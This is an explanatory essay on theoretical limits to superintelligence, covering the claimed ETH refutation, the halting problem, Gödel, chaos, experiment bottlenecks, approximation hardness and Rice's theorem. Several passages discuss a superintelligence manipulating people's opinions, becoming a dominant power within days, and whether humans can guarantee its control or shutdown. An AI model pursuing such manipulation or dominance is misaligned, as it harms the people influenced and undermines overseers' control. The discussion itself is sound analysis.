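A supposed limit may turn out to be false if it is a conjecture rather than a theorem. One such conjecture is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some fixed number c above zero, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Methods that take about 1.31^n steps are compatible with this, since 1.31^n is about 2^(0.39n). To refute the hypothesis, someone would have to find a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

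On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues, in the revised version of their report, call the results "candidate refutations". According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI says its model found the proof on 16 October and Lean, the proof-checking language, verified it a day later. Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to examine the work with Ryan Williams of MIT, but said nobody should treat their participation as certification.

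The refutation is very probably correct. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali quickly wrote simpler proofs of their own. The post's author had not checked OpenAI's proof but considered the hypothesis "toast". In early December, Eurasia Review still described the refutations as claims, and the three reviewers do not appear to have announced a verdict.

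If the refutation holds, it removes the support for many other supposed limits. Hundreds of papers prove that, if ETH is true, a particular problem needs at least a certain amount of time. For example, ETH implies that finding the largest group of people who all know one another takes exponential time in the worst case. Some of these limits may still be true, but researchers would need to prove them in another way. A stronger version of the hypothesis, which other papers rely on, would also be false.

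The refutation would not show that P equals NP, because the new method is still slower than any fixed power of n. Nor will it speed up computers, as *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) notes. OpenAI's method takes about

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, apart from a smaller factor, and its paper leaves the constant C unspecified. Suppose C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. With 1,000 drugs, the exponent would be 1.05n, which is worse than trying every combination. With a million drugs it would be 0.97n. The method would overtake the old 1.31^n methods only beyond about 10^160 drugs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A different C would change these figures, but the exponent would still improve extremely slowly.

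The researchers disagree about the long-term effects. Impagliazzo expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field, while Williams thinks the result may lead to much more efficient computing in many areas (The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*). Williams had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, so not everyone had accepted it as a limit. Still, anyone who had used it in early October to work out what an ASI could never compute would probably have been proved wrong within weeks.

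The refutation also slightly weakens the case for P ≠ NP, because people had failed for decades to find a method like this one. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would still give fast methods for all of them.

### The halting problem

Some problems are impossible for any computer, however much time it has. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will stop or run forever.

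Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. If H outputs "it stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "it runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own code, H's output about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

An ASI could not build a perfect checker that finds every fault in every possible program. But *What are the limits of superintelligence?* points out that it could build one that sometimes returns "unknown" and is otherwise always right. It could also avoid writing programs that it cannot analyse, just as an engineer can build a safe bridge without being able to predict how every conceivable bridge would behave.

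Turing proved that no general method can determine whether every program eventually stops, but particular cases can still be settled. For example, one can write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops only if it finds one. The proof by Alpöge and Claude implies that this program runs forever.

Mathematicians do not know exactly how large a simple machine must be before the standard axioms of mathematics can fail to settle whether it ever stops. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished working out which machines with five internal states and two symbols stop when they start with a blank tape. Johannes Riebel had already described a similar machine with 748 states that runs forever if the standard axioms are consistent, although those axioms cannot prove that it does. The threshold is therefore more than 5 states and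 at most 748.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Kurt Gödel had proved a related limit on mathematics in 1931. His two incompleteness theorems apply to any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and is stated precisely enough for a computer to check proofs. The first, in its modern form, shows that some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved from those axioms. The second shows that the axioms cannot prove their own consistency. Adding an unprovable truth as a new axiom does not solve the problem, because other truths remain unprovable from the larger set.

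An ASI that reasoned from a fixed set of consistent axioms could not settle every mathematical question, nor could it use those axioms to prove that they never lead to a contradiction. But an ASI does not need to know every truth about whole numbers to cure a disease, and it could adopt new axioms when it found good reasons for them, as mathematicians do.

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorems limit machines but not people, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. They reason that for any machine that proves theorems, we can construct a statement that it cannot prove but that we can see is true. If they were right, human understanding would exceed what any computer could do. Penrose thinks this may involve physics that no computer can simulate, but Genewein and colleagues note that most researchers accept the opposite view.

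The argument works only if we know that the machine's axioms are consistent, because otherwise we can't know that Gödel's statement is true. People are often wrong about consistency. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction. A machine could also reason that the statement is true if the axioms are consistent, which is often as much as we can establish. So incompleteness gives no reason to expect a machine to do worse at mathematics than a person.

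### From these limits to a case against superintelligence

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who argues from exponential growth and similar patterns that AI will not quickly improve itself to enormous intelligence. If the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could do twice as much work, but the mind it designed would be only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70% of the AI's own intelligence. The arithmetic is right, but no theorem establishes that the work grows with the square. The calculation also holds computing power fixed, although an AI could buy more computers.

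Another argument, from the philosophy of science, is that creating superintelligence depends on growth in computing power, which physical limits restrict whatever kind of machine we use. Quantum computers, which some people hope will remove this barrier, cannot solve the halting problem and probably cannot solve NP-complete problems quickly. The argument's conclusion is therefore that quantum computers will not lead to superintelligence through greater computing power.

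The claims about quantum computers are mostly correct. Measuring a quantum computer returns only one of the possible answers, and the computer needs extra steps to make the right one likely, so it can't simply try every answer at once. The best general quantum search takes about 2^(n/2) steps, compared with 2^n for an ordinary search, so the doctor could handle twice as many drugs but would still face exponential growth. Much larger gains are possible for problems with a special structure, such as splitting a number into its prime factors. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that an AI-assisted proof announced on 6 November suggests such structure is necessary for an exponential gain, at least when we count how often the computer reads its input. The proof has passed a check in Lean but has not yet been peer reviewed.

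However, a superintelligence would not need to cross any of these barriers. Human brains reached their present ability without solving the halting problem or finding a fast method for every problem in NP, and DeepMind's definition of ASI requires only that a machine outperform large groups of people.

DeepMind's threshold is at least 100,000 person-years of work in about a year, so to match such a group a machine would need roughly the computing power of 100,000 brains. Carlsmith's central estimate is 10^15 operations a second per brain, which makes the total 10^20. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, Landauer's minimum power for this is about 290 watts, much less than an electric kettle uses. If the brain performs 10^17 operations a second, the top of Carlsmith's main range, the minimum rises to 29 kilowatts, still less than a small car's engine produces.

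Even with H100 chips, the central estimate requires only 100,000 chips and about 70 megawatts, roughly the output of a small power station. The physical limits on computing allow more than enough computation for an ASI, so they are not a reason to think that one is impossible. The right software may still be extremely hard to write, and the machine might need data or experiments that more computing cannot replace.

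## Limits set by chaos, experiment and time

A machine with as much computing power as physics allows would still have to observe the world and act on it. Its measurements would never be exact, its experiments would take time, and anything it built would need materials. These constraints would probably hold back an ASI long before it reached the physical limits on computing.

### How small errors grow

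In a chaotic system, a small error about the present grows exponentially into a large error about the future. If the error starts at δ₀, then after time t it is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt)

Here λ (lambda) is the rate at which errors grow in that system. A forecast stays useful until its error reaches Δ, the largest we can tolerate. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

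Because of the logarithm, making the initial error ten times smaller adds the same amount of time, (ln 10)/λ, however good the measurements already are.

Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. A forecaster knows today's temperatures to within 0.25 °C and considers a forecast useless once it could be wrong by 8 °C. The error has to double five times to get that large, so she can forecast ten days ahead. The table shows how far ahead she could forecast with better instruments.

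| Initial error (°C) | Improvement | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | 10 days |
| 0.025 | 10 times | 16.6 days |
| 0.0025 | 100 times | 23.3 days |
| 0.00000025 | 1,000,000 times | 49.9 days |

Each tenfold improvement in instrument precision extends a weather forecast by about 6.6 days. Instruments a million times better would add only about 40 days, so a forecaster in January still could not tell whether it would rain on a particular day in June.

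The growth rate in this example is invented, but ten days is realistic. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, report that after about that long, historical averages for a place predict its weather better than simulations do. The table probably overstates how much better instruments would help. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement would add less time than the last.

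Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Oslo on a particular day three years from now, but we can be confident that January there will be colder than July. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can often predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems, and that a superintelligence might find patterns we have missed. But in more complicated systems, the statistics themselves may change unpredictably.

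### Heninger's pinball calculation

Heninger and Johnson wanted to challenge the assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform people at almost everything. They connect this assumption with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore calculate the whole future. They reply that in a chaotic system, knowing the present approximately is not enough to predict the distant future, even approximately.

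Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. A ball bounces without friction between three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres. The gap L between any two discs is at least 5 centimetres. Suppose the ball is a tiny distance d to one side of its expected path. Because the disc is curved, the ball hits a part of the surface that faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles that difference, so the actual and expected paths separate at an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time the ball reaches the next disc, they are at least

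2Ld/R = 5d

apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five.

If somebody launched the ball with an error no larger than an atom, about 10^−10 metres, the error after 12 bounces would be at least

5^12 × 10^−10 m ≈ 2.4 cm

The uncertainty in the ball's position grows larger than the radius of a disc, so nobody could tell whether the ball would hit the next disc. A more precise launch would not help because, by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

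With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the error would exceed 6 centimetres after four bounces. Making the launcher a million times more accurate, to the width of an atom, would extend the forecast from about three bounces to about twelve.

This is one of the clearest known limits on a particular capability, since it holds for every possible mind and is low enough to matter. But it applies to predicting a ball that nobody touches. Heninger also claims that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan to do consistently well, which does not follow. He describes how professionals avoid the discs, catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them.

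### Steering without predicting

Several replies on the online forum LessWrong make this objection. The longest, in the discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, argues that an agent that can control a system has less need for long-range forecasts.

Suppose a machine could use a magnet to nudge the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path after every bounce. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disc, and the machine would correct it again. It could keep the ball bouncing indefinitely, even though it could predict only about three bounces ahead.

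Engineers already control unstable systems in this way. A tokamak, a type of experimental fusion reactor, holds extremely hot gas that would escape within milliseconds if fast control systems did not keep adjusting the magnetic field. According to the same reply, speed, accuracy and strength can substitute for one another, so a very fast controller can work with poor predictions and weak pushes.

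Another way to manage without a prediction is to prepare for every outcome. A hospital that cannot predict which visitor will have a heart attack can still put a defibrillator on every floor. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly says that people handle weather partly by finding ways to live with whatever comes.

However, steering works only while the controller stays in contact with the system. If the magnet could act only after every fifth bounce, an error of a tenth of a millimetre would grow to about 31 centimetres between corrections, and the machine would lose control of the ball. Steering also requires enough force or enough knowledge. In principle, a tiny push at the right moment could divert a hurricane, but choosing the right push requires accurately predicting its effect.

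Another commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* notes that less intelligent opponents with quicker feedback might undo a superintelligence's small interventions, and could make their choices hard to predict by basing them on random numbers.

Preparing for every outcome can also take too many resources. Someone who cannot predict a lottery could buy every ticket, but would usually spend more than the prize is worth. Sometimes people also want the prediction itself. For example, steering another ball would not help a court determine where an untouched ball would have gone on its thirtieth bounce.

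### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson also apply their argument to people. They report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or regularly. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale disturbances into differences in behaviour. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

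There is limited evidence on whether the brain is chaotic. The research group AI Impacts describes the answer as "less clear than we had hoped", though it considers chaos possible at almost every scale that matters to behaviour. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) reports a computational analysis by two neuroscientists suggesting that brains might use chaos to calculate probabilities.

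Even if brains are chaotic, a manipulator rarely needs to know exactly what someone will do. The AI in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could adjust its argument after each reply, and it changed people's opinions considerably on average. Chaos might do more to prevent lasting control. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests that if an AI had to keep intervening to control someone, that person could escape its influence by going on a retreat in the countryside. The AI's effect on opinions faded over several months, which would fit this idea, but ordinary forgetting could explain it just as well.

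Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos would also make it much harder to copy a brain into a computer, since an accurate model of a neuron might have to include its proteins or even its atoms. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could copy a particular person's future thoughts, but a weaker reason to doubt that machines could be as able as people, because if the brain uses chaos as a source of randomness, a program could use a random number generator.

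### Sotala on expertise and prediction

Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that uncertainty overwhelms any forecast beyond a certain time, and that this fundamentally limits intelligent decisions. Kaj Sotala considered such arguments in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), which *Physica Scripta* published in 2017, by examining how people become experts.

According to the research he reviews, experts build detailed mental representations of their field, which tell them what to notice and what to expect. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once how to fight it. If a situation is unfamiliar, she can simulate it in her head, for example to check whether a rescue harness would injure the person wearing it.

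Experts need clear feedback to develop these representations. Sotala cites a comparison by the psychologist James Shanteau in which chess masters and weather forecasters perform well, while stockbrokers and parole officers perform badly. Weather forecasters do well even though the atmosphere is chaotic, because they forecast over short periods and soon find out whether they were right.

Sotala gives several reasons why AI could do better than human experts. People's mental simulations seem to include only about three causes and six steps. He describes a professor who used inflation, unemployment and exchange rates to forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. The forecast was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than the professor expected because he had not allowed for the government's reluctance to close factories. An AI could simulate thousands of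 causes and, after each mistake, add whatever it had missed.

He also argues that how predictable a field is depends partly on who is trying to predict it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories. Anyone who judged the limits of forecasting before then would have set them much too low.

Sotala concludes that limits on prediction do not "pose much of a meaningful upper bound on AI's capabilities". An expert at a game usually cannot calculate a winning plan from the first move, but can still beat a novice by responding better as the game develops. Similarly, an AI could achieve a great deal without foreseeing every step.

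This is a good reply to anyone who infers a general ceiling from limits on forecasting, but it does not remove the limits on particular forecasts. Sotala himself cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who consider long-term political forecasting impossible because historical developments are too complex. They point out that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

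Sotala's suggestion that an AI might become a dominant power within days or weeks is less well supported. It depends on how much the AI could learn without waiting for the outside world. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing live opponents, and an AI could study records of human conversation in a similar way. Sotala thinks mathematics and software security would also require little outside interaction, but he accepts that physics would probably need new experiments.

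### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei examines what would limit a very intelligent AI. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that these copies would transform the world within days and the idea that they would add very little.

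He suggests measuring the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more we achieve by adding intelligence while everything else stays the same. He compares this with an air force that needs both planes and pilots. If each plane needs one pilot, then

planes in the air = the smaller of (planes, pilots)

Extra intelligence may be very valuable until something else runs short, just as extra pilots are useful only until every plane has one. The table lists the factors that Amodei thinks could run short or otherwise limit an AI, with possible ways around them.

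| Limiting factor | Example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells grow at their own pace | Find a faster experiment that answers the same question |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the data to choose between theories of particles | Build a larger particle accelerator |
| Complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity can be chaotic | Choose a plan that does not need the prediction |
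| Human constraints | Regulation has held back nuclear power | Persuade people to change the rules |
| Physical law | Nothing can travel faster than light | None |

Amodei expects intelligence to find more ways around these obstacles over time, except for physical laws. A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that nobody can be confident that most of the obstacles are unavoidable. This is a fair objection to any firm estimate of how much the obstacles would slow an AI down, but Amodei does not claim they are permanent.

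Some discoveries seem to have come late mainly because nobody had the idea sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but by Amodei's account they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Partly because of such cases, he guesses that AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as frequent. But he is very sceptical that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and some cannot begin until others have finished.

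An AI might try to avoid this delay by simulating its experiments. Genewein and colleagues point out that this works only if the simulation is precise enough, and that it may not be for the weather, living organisms, economies and societies. Large simulations also take time to run, though less on faster computers.

Genewein and colleagues describe a further limit on handling matter. Some logically possible arrangements of atoms cannot exist in a finite space or with a finite amount of energy.

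### A research loop with faster thinking

The following calculation shows how much slow experiments could hold back a fast mind. Suppose a laboratory is searching for a new antibiotic. In each round of research, its staff spend 30 days analysing the last results and deciding what to test next, and then 10 days growing bacteria to test it. An AI takes over the thinking and does it 1,000 times faster. The 30 days shrink to 43 minutes, or 0.03 days, but the bacteria grow no faster. The overall gain is

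(30 + 10) / (0.03 + 10) ≈ 4

So thinking that is 1,000 times faster makes the research only four times faster. More generally, if thinking takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the gain is

G = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. As s grows, G approaches 1/(1 − p) but never reaches it.

| Share of time spent thinking | Gain if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Gain if thinking is instantaneous |
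|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 91 | 100 |

How much an AI speeds up research depends far more on how much of the work is thinking than on how fast the AI thinks. The speedup could be very large in mathematics, where researchers rarely wait for an experiment.

The calculation assumes that the AI runs the same experiments as people did, in the same order. A more intelligent researcher would probably choose better ones. If the original staff needed 20 rounds to find the antibiotic, they would take 800 days. The AI would need about 200 days for the same 20 rounds. If it chose its experiments well enough to need only five rounds, it would take 50 days, which is 16 times faster than the original staff.

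If none of the 20 experiments depended on another's result, a laboratory with enough equipment could run them all at once and finish in about 10 days, 80 times faster than the original staff. If each experiment depended on the one before, extra equipment would not help. The minimum time is therefore the number of rounds that must run in sequence multiplied by the length of each. A cleverer AI might reduce both numbers, for instance by inventing a test that detects the drug's effect in one day instead of ten, but nobody can say in advance by how much.

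Sotala's scenario of an AI that becomes dominant within days would therefore require a route with very few slow steps. Writing software might be such a route. A plan that needed even five of these ten-day experiments in sequence would take 50 days.

### Slow progress and unreachable goals

The ten-day experiment limits how soon the laboratory can find its antibiotic, but not whether it eventually will. In a century, the staff could complete about 900 rounds without the AI, and the AI could complete about 3,600. If the discovery needs 2,000 rounds, the AI would make it within the century, while the staff would need longer but could still make it if they kept going.

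The limit on predicting pinball is different because more time does not remove it. If Heninger's physics is right, no person or machine will ever be able to predict the thirtieth bounce of an untouched ball, however long they study the game.

A lack of data can be a temporary or a permanent limit. Physicists who lack data about particles may get it once somebody builds a larger accelerator. But if a man died of an unknown infection in 1850 and nothing remains of his body or his medical records, even a superintelligence may never be able to find out which infection killed him.

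Unlimited time also does not guarantee success, because the gains from each round of research might shrink like the halving improvements in Walsh's example. To show that an ASI could never achieve something, we would need to know that the required experiments are impossible or that no number of them would be enough, not just that they are slow.

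## Why proven limits do not show what can be achieved

Physics, mathematics and slow experiments all limit what an ASI could do, but knowing these limits rarely answers the questions people ask about it. Genewein and colleagues list limits ranging from the speed of light to Gödel's theorems, but acknowledge that these do not "easily allow for making predictions" about whether an ASI could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain, or restore the pre-industrial climate and wildlife.

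Take the climate. The air contains about 425 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 280 before the industrial age, so somebody would have to remove about 1.1 trillion tonnes of it. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for separating a gas from a mixture, which at this concentration is about 4.5 × 10^8 joules per tonne. The total is

1.1 × 10^12 × 4.5 × 10^8 ≈ 5 × 10^20 joules

This is slightly less energy than the world uses in a year. The oceans would release more gas as the air cleared, which might double the energy needed. So thermodynamics permits the removal, but it does not show whether anyone could build machines that work near the minimum, power them and store the gas.

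The limits do settle part of the question about wildlife. Some species died out without leaving any DNA, or even a specimen, and an ASI almost certainly could not restore an animal whose genes it had no way to discover. A limit can therefore settle whether a task is achievable once we know exactly what the task requires. Genewein and colleagues explain why this is uncommon, though mostly for computing.

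### Chess and the travelling salesman

Most proofs that a problem is hard concern finding the exact best answer in every possible case. People seldom need that much.

Genewein and colleagues write that an ASI will not be able to play provably perfect chess, because the search would take too long. Chess has roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions. A computer that performed 10^20 operations a second, about as many as 100,000 brains by Carlsmith's central estimate, would need about 10^17 years just to visit each position once.

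A proof of perfect play need not examine every position in a game. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play in draughts leads to a draw. The proof took about 10^14 calculations, although the game has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Chess may have similar shortcuts, but nobody knows of one that would make perfect play feasible to compute.

Imperfect programs have beaten the best humans for decades anyway. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that a small advantage on each move adds up to an almost certain win. Suppose a human makes a losing mistake on 1% of moves and a program on 0.1%. Over 60 moves, the chance of at least one such mistake is

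1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45% for the human

1 − 0.999^60 ≈ 6% for the program

The same essay criticises Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, for arguing that people who work on computationally hard problems will never run out of work. Myhrvold himself mentioned that machines play chess and Go at superhuman levels, yet both games are computationally hard in the sense he had in mind.

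In the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of places, we can measure how close a good approximate answer is to the best one. Eurasia Review gives the length of Helsgaun's route through Sweden as 855,597 units. Within about three months of his finding it, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better route could save at most 69 units, or 0.008%. They took almost another year to close that gap.

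Much larger cases are also manageable. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible route. On a delivery round of about 1,000 kilometres, that would add at most 474 metres.

The hardest cases may also differ from those people meet in practice. Trying every combination of 90 drugs would take the doctor's computer billions of years. But the essay describes a planning program that solved a puzzle of the same general kind, with almost 20 million yes-or-no choices, in 14.5 seconds. The puzzle came from a standard planning test, and the program never had to undo a choice.

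Ramez Naam cited protein folding as a problem whose difficulty can grow exponentially. But most proteins in living cells must fold quickly to work, so evolution has filtered out many of the worst cases. AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of most of these proteins well without solving the general problem.

### When even a good approximation is hard

A proof that an ASI could not do something useful would usually have to rule out good approximate answers as well as perfect ones. Genewein and colleagues say that researchers understand the limits on approximate answers much less well than the limits on exact ones, but some proofs that rule out good approximations exist.

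One concerns the doctor's drug rules. Suppose she gives up on satisfying every rule and tries to satisfy as many as she can, which computer scientists call MAX-3SAT. She could toss a coin for each drug. A rule with conditions on three different drugs fails only if all three tosses go against it, which has a probability of

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

On average, then, the coins satisfy 7/8 of the rules, or 875 out of 1,000. A simple procedure can guarantee at least that many. In 1997 the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a share larger than 7/8 by any fixed amount, even on lists where some combination would satisfy every rule. On long enough lists, an ASI that had to answer quickly could not guarantee noticeably more than the coins achieve on average.

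The travelling salesman problem can be even worse if the costs follow no pattern. Suppose a traveller wants to visit 100 cities by air and return home. Flights between some pairs of cities cost €1, and all others cost €1 billion. A trip that uses only €1 flights costs €100, and any other trip costs more than €1 billion.

Suppose a method always finds a trip that costs at most a million times the lowest possible price. Whenever a €100 trip exists, the method must find one for at most €100 million, and only a trip made up entirely of cheap flights costs that little. But determining whether such a trip exists is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee even this.

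The shortest route is far easier to approximate on a flat map, because a detour can never be shorter than the direct line. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found methods that get as close to the shortest route as we like. For any chosen precision, the time these methods take grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of places. A small change to a problem can therefore determine whether it has an excellent approximate solution or no useful one.

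### Why few practical goals have such limits

Håstad's result, like many about computational difficulty, depends on a conjecture. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look if the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds.

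Strong limits that need no conjecture are rare. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a possible new one, which two researchers noticed inside OpenAI's paper on multiplying tables of numbers. It concerns checking whether a list of n items contains a duplicate. According to their analysis, a circuit for this needs at least about

n × (log n)^a

logic gates, where a is a fixed number above zero. Earlier proofs for general circuits and comparable problems had shown only that the number of gates must grow in proportion to n. The new limit is barely higher, and specialists have not yet confirmed it. If it is this difficult to prove a limit on spotting duplicates, we should not expect a similar proof about curing a disease any time soon.

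A proof also needs an exact definition of success, which most practical goals lack. Someone who wants a cure will usually welcome a drug that works for nine patients in ten, or one that makes a fatal disease manageable. A theorem that ruled out a perfect cure would not rule out either drug. Similarly, Håstad's theorem implies that some lists of rules are hard if P ≠ NP, but a doctor may never encounter one of those lists.

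People can also change the problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of a warehouse robot that is worse than a human at finding its way around. The owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always determine its position. Even if someone proved that robots could not navigate an unmarked warehouse, robots might still be able to run a warehouse with markings.

Some limits apply only to one way of doing a task. Any method that sorts a million records by comparing them two at a time provably needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But a hospital can sort a million patient records by age by putting each one into one of about 120 piles, one for each year of age. That takes a million steps and no comparisons, so the limit does not apply.

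### Kolmogorov's structure function

If theory cannot tell us how good an approximation can be when it uses little computation, we may have to search for the best one. Genewein and colleagues suggest that for many problems this may be the only way to learn how good an approximation can be and how much computation it would need. They support this with a result about data compression.

We can describe the string 1100111100110000 exactly as "write each digit of 10110100 twice". If we accept some errors, we can use a shorter instruction.

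| Instruction | Correct digits out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Write sixteen zeros | 8 |
| Write 1100 four times | 8 |
| Write eight ones, then eight zeros | 12 |
| Write each digit of 10110100 twice | 16 |

The third instruction gets three-quarters of the digits right, but someone who had tried only the first two might conclude that no short instruction could do better than guessing. The length of the exact description does not indicate how well the third instruction will do, and the easiest way to find out is to try it.

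The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov devised a function that measures how good the best description of a given length can be. For a string x and a limit of α bits, his structure function is

h_x(α) = the smallest log₂|S| for any set S that contains x and has K(S) ≤ α

Here S is a finite set of strings, |S| is the number of strings in it, and K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists them all. An incomplete description narrows x down to a set S of candidates, and picking out x then takes log₂|S| more bits. For example, "any sixteen binary digits" leaves 2^16 candidates for our string, so we still need 16 bits. "Any eight binary digits, each written twice" leaves 2^8, so we need only 8.

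As α increases, the function falls towards zero. For some strings it falls steadily, and for others it stays high until the description is long enough to state a hidden pattern, then drops suddenly. Nikolai Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi showed in 2004 that the function can take almost any falling shape, and that no program can calculate it for every string. According to Genewein and colleagues, the only way to find its values is to run all the programs, starting with the shortest. Even this may not give a final answer, because some programs never stop.

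The result is relevant to AI because a system that can predict the next digit of a string can compress the string by leaving that digit out and restoring it later. Genewein and colleagues conclude that AGI and ASI inherit this unpredictability.

That conclusion is too strong if it means that nobody can predict how well an ASI could do at a particular task. The structure function result covers all possible strings, so it is also a worst-case result. It would be inconsistent to dismiss such results when they limit an ASI but rely on one when it limits forecasters.

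For some problems, people have found out how good an answer can be without finding the best one. Håstad determined the best possible guarantee for MAX-3SAT, assuming P ≠ NP, without running every program. Researchers working on the traveling salesman problem for Sweden knew that no route could be more than 0.008% shorter than Helsgaun's long before they knew whether a shorter one existed.

OpenAI claims to have found another such limit. Root.cz reports that the company published a faster version of the Fourier transform, a calculation that mobile phones and medical scanners use to process signals. The usual method takes about n × log n steps, and the new one about n × √(log n). For a million data points, that would be about 4.5 times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors. OpenAI also claims to have proved a matching lower limit on the number of steps for methods of a certain type. The old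 method had been the fastest known for more than 60 years, so its record was a poor guide to where the limit was.

Genewein and colleagues hedge their broader claim, saying only that many problems "may" be like this. The examples support the weaker view that we can predict how good an approximation will be for some problems but not others, and that we have no general way to tell which are which.

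### Rice's theorem and tests of machines

A theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953 does not prove that nobody can know an ASI's abilities in advance, though it might seem to. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether the program ever outputs a certain number. Unless every program has such a property or none does, no test can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

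The proof builds on the halting problem. Suppose we had a test that could determine whether any program ever prescribes a fatal dose. For any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P without showing its output and then prescribes a fatal dose if P stops. Q prescribes a fatal dose exactly when P stops, so we could find out whether P stops by testing Q. Since no test can determine that for every P, our test cannot exist.

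In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that people cannot, in general, guarantee control of a superintelligence. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Fox (2024) examined whether such arguments work for any trait we might want in a machine, such as being moral or staying confined. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem cannot settle the question in general, so a test for such a trait may be possible.

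Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes when it has unlimited time, but we often care about other properties, such as how quickly it works. We can check whether a program will answer a given question within an hour by running it for an hour.

Even when no test works for every program, we can prove things about particular programs. For example, a drug pump might be programmed to give a patient the dose a nurse requests, or 5 milligrams if she requests more than that. Anyone who reads the program can see that the pump never gives more than 5 milligrams. Fox likewise allows that proofs may be possible for certain designs, such as a proof that people can switch a machine off. Such a proof would need precise descriptions of both the machine and the trait being proved, which is a serious obstacle for a trait like being moral.

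Rice's theorem also does not show that the ceiling on what an ASI could do is unknowable. It concerns whether a given program has a property. To find the ceiling, we need to know whether at least one possible program has a certain capability, and a single working example would prove that one does. The theorem does, however, rule out one very general way of checking a machine's abilities from its code.

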